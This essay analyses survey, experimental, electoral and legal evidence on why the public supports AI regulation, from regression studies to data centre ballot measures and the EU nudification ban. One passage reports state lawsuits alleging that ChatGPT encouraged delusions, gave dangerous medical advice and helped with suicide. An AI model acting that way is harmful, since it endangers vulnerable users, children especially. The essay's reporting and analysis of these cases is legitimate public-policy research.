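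A fear can appear to matter just because it correlates with another fear that does. If fear of scams correlated with support at 0.40 and fear of losing control added nothing, fear of losing control would still have a raw correlation with support of 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.19, because the two fears correlate at 0.48. In a survey of 1,000 people, that would easily be statistically significant.

Partial correlations can also mislead because a single survey question measures a worry imperfectly. Controlling for the answer removes only part of that worry's influence, and what remains may make other worries look more important than they are. Partial correlations don't show causation either. Someone who wants strict rules for other reasons could come to believe a story because it justifies those rules.

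### What regression studies find

Regression extends the same idea to many variables at once. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. They measured perceived risk by combining four questions, about human extinction and about harm to the respondent, Americans and future generations. They then tested how well this measure predicted support for slowing AI development and for three bans, including one on AI smarter than humans.

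| Predictor | Slowing AI: raw correlation | Slowing AI: full model | Bans: raw correlation | Bans: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government on AI | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

Each figure from the full model shows how many standard deviations support changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. Demographic traits alone explained 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

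Perceived risk also predicted support for bans somewhat better than it predicted support for slowing down, as we would expect if belief matters more for drastic measures.

Among people with similar views on risk, companies and technology, those who trusted government more were slightly more supportive. The raw correlation in the government row is close to zero because people who trust government also tend to trust AI companies and see less risk, which hides this link.

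Bullock and colleagues can't tell which story matters, because their measure of risk combines extinction and personal harm. Its four questions have an average correlation of about 0.65, judging by their alpha of 0.88. The data are public, so another researcher could analyze the four questions separately. This would distinguish extinction from other harms but not scams from job losses, because the survey didn't ask about specific causes of personal harm.

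*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers depend on which others. Support for legal regulation depended largely on whether respondents thought current rules went far enough, and not directly on their concerns. But this link is partly true by definition, because thinking the rules are too weak is nearly the same as wanting stronger ones. Among people who saw AI mainly as a risk, concerns about different subjects were tightly connected, which fits the rival hypothesis.

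### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Participants chose between proposals for regulating AI whose features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

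Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. Where the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time, a much smaller majority than the 86% in the Quinnipiac poll. It may be smaller because respondents also had to weigh the other two features, and because the analysis included people who failed an attention check and may have chosen at random.

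Every respondent in the experiment judged proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and read about the benefits and risks in each area before judging its proposals. This makes the experiment an unusually useful test of the simple hypothesis, because general concern about AI can't explain differences between the areas when the same people judged all three.

Respondents' preference for safety was almost equally strong for policing, warfare and the workplace. They wanted governments rather than firms to write the rules for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace. They also favoured international rules more strongly for warfare than for the other two. The kind of danger therefore seems to affect which remedy people want more than how strongly they want one.

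Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as more of a risk had a stronger preference for safety. They measured perceived risk with one question about whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, so the result is about general concern and not belief in any particular story. Whether people were on the political left or right made no difference to their preferences.

### Distrust of companies and of government

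Many Americans suspect the motives of AI companies. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought these companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were doing it to gain more power. But 71% thought the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have thought they wanted both power and these advances. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

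Individual-level data suggest that this widespread distrust contributes less to the broad support for rules than it might appear to. In the seven-country study, people who distrusted technology firms were not significantly more likely to say that AI needs regulation. In Bullock and colleagues' full model, trust in companies slightly reduced support for slowing AI and had no clear effect on support for bans.

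Distrust might still affect support indirectly. If people see AI as risky because they think its makers are careless, a model that controls for perceived risk will leave out part of the effect of distrust. Before Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to their model, trust in companies was about twice as strongly linked to support for slowing AI (−0.27 instead of −0.14), and its link to support for bans was significant.

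British evidence suggests that resentment of rich companies can unite people who agree on little else. In *UK Compass*, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Of the messages tested, only the one presenting regulation as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires appealed to both Green and Reform UK voters. That message does not describe AI going wrong, which suggests that people can support regulation because of who gains from AI as well as what it might do.

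Many people who distrust the government still want it to act. In the same survey, 80% distrusted the UK government's ability to control AI and 85% wanted stronger laws, so at least 65% held both views. Chioma, a policy researcher in one of the focus groups, argued that only government can make rules, so people had to demand that it become capable of making them.

### Experiments that change the story

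If believing a story leads people to support its remedy, making the story more or less credible should change that support. Most experiments that test this have been about jobs, and their results don't favour this simple hypothesis.

Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) describes three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. The experiments took place before ChatGPT, when fewer people had seen software do office work.

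UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a later experiment by Zhang and Anil Menon with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read forecasts that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and a fourth group served as a control. All three forecasts made people more aware of the risk, but only the one for 2060 significantly raised their worry about losing jobs. The researchers suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption. A more urgent story can therefore fail to raise people's worry before they even consider remedies.

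Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) tried to make the jobs story less alarming by giving Americans and Germans scientific information on the likely effects of automation. The information reduced their concern, but demand for government policy rose in some groups and fell in others, depending on what people had previously believed about the future of work.

At least one result points in the other direction. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology.

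Most of these studies measured opinions, which take little effort to give. In an experiment with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) also recorded whether people signed petitions on Change.org. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action, even though participants knew little about the subject.

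An experiment could test the two hypotheses directly by giving some participants a story about job losses and then asking everyone about a tax on AI and about safety tests. Researchers would calculate

matching effect = (effect of the jobs story on support for the tax) − (effect of the jobs story on support for the tests)

If the story raised support for the tax by 6 points and for the tests by 5, the matching effect would be only 1 point, and most of the story's influence would be common to both measures. The researchers would need to choose measures that about half the public already supports, because support that starts at 86% can't rise much, and that limit would make a matching effect appear even if there were none.

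### Data centres on the ballot

Votes test stated support better than polls because votes have consequences. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. According to the news organisation Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

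Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of these opponents, 72% mentioned electricity costs and 64% mentioned water use. These local concerns probably explain most of the opposition, and a resident can have both while considering AI harmless or even using it every day.

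Fear of AI may still have added votes. People who dislike AI have few chances to vote against it, and a local data centre is something they can stop. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of likely voters would ban a local data centre if the alternative was to build it under no AI-specific rules. A larger share, 65%, opposed one in the Quinnipiac poll, which did not mention such rules. The questions and samples differ, but the comparison gives no sign that a lack of AI rules is the main objection.

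Pollsters could measure how much AI adds to local opposition by asking some residents about a data centre and others about a factory that would use the same amount of power and water. If opposition were equally strong, AI failure stories would have added little. This matters to campaigners who hope to turn local anger into national safety laws, because people who object only to their electricity bills might lose interest once a company moves its data centre elsewhere or offers to pay for the power.

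### The midterm elections

The same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly. This is weak evidence about what voters wanted, since a group that backed the winning party's candidates would have done well even if no voters had thought about AI.

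Few voters rank AI among the most important issues. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* notes that AI had not reached Americans' top 20 issues despite a year of heavy coverage, although it was rising quickly. The paper distinguishes negative feeling from a backlash, in which people demand specific and punitive policies, and argues that negative feeling can last a long time without a backlash. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about AI causing job losses, including losing his own job to self-driving trucks. But he told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

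People who believe the same story can also disagree about how strongly to regulate AI. In Verasight's survey, concern about job losses, at 78%, was the most consistent result across groups. Both parties favoured some regulation, but Democrats wanted significantly more.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and children

A failure story seems to have mattered more in the courts. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide or failed to discourage it.

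These allegations closely follow the stories about dependency that became prominent after the Raine family's lawsuit in 2025. They involve identifiable victims and a company to hold responsible. Most state attorneys general are elected, so public concern about children may have made the suits attractive to them.

However, the law also made this story easier to act on than others. A state can accuse a company of misleading its customers without waiting for Congress, but it would struggle to sue over an extinction that hasn't happened or over lawful job cuts. The attorneys general may also have responded to the evidence in private lawsuits rather than to public opinion.

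### Europe's ban on nudification apps

The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This is the closest match between a story and its remedy in recent legislation. The ban followed the scandal over Grok and deals with one kind of misuse.

The same amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed other protections. According to The National Law Review, it delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, where a biased or faulty system could keep someone from getting a job or a loan.

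If broad public concern had been driving legislation, it should have discouraged the delay. Lobbying explains the delay better, since the heads of more than 40 European companies publicly asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. A practical reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Many companies had an interest in delaying the duties for high-risk systems, but few would publicly defend nudification apps.

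### The proposed American ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

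The bill fits the misalignment story closely, but it goes further than most voters choose to when they have other options. In Bullock and colleagues' 2023 survey, support for banning AI smarter than humans averaged 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, three times as many voters chose mandatory standards as an outright ban.

Lack of support can't be the whole explanation, because Congress has not made independent safety standards compulsory either, though 86% of Americans want them. The AI Policy Institute also found that overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal it tested, yet President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to challenge such laws. Companies that oppose a rule have money and staff to fight it, while most of its supporters vote on other issues. A legislator can therefore disappoint a very large majority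 on AI with little political risk, unless a story makes enough of those people consider AI when they vote.
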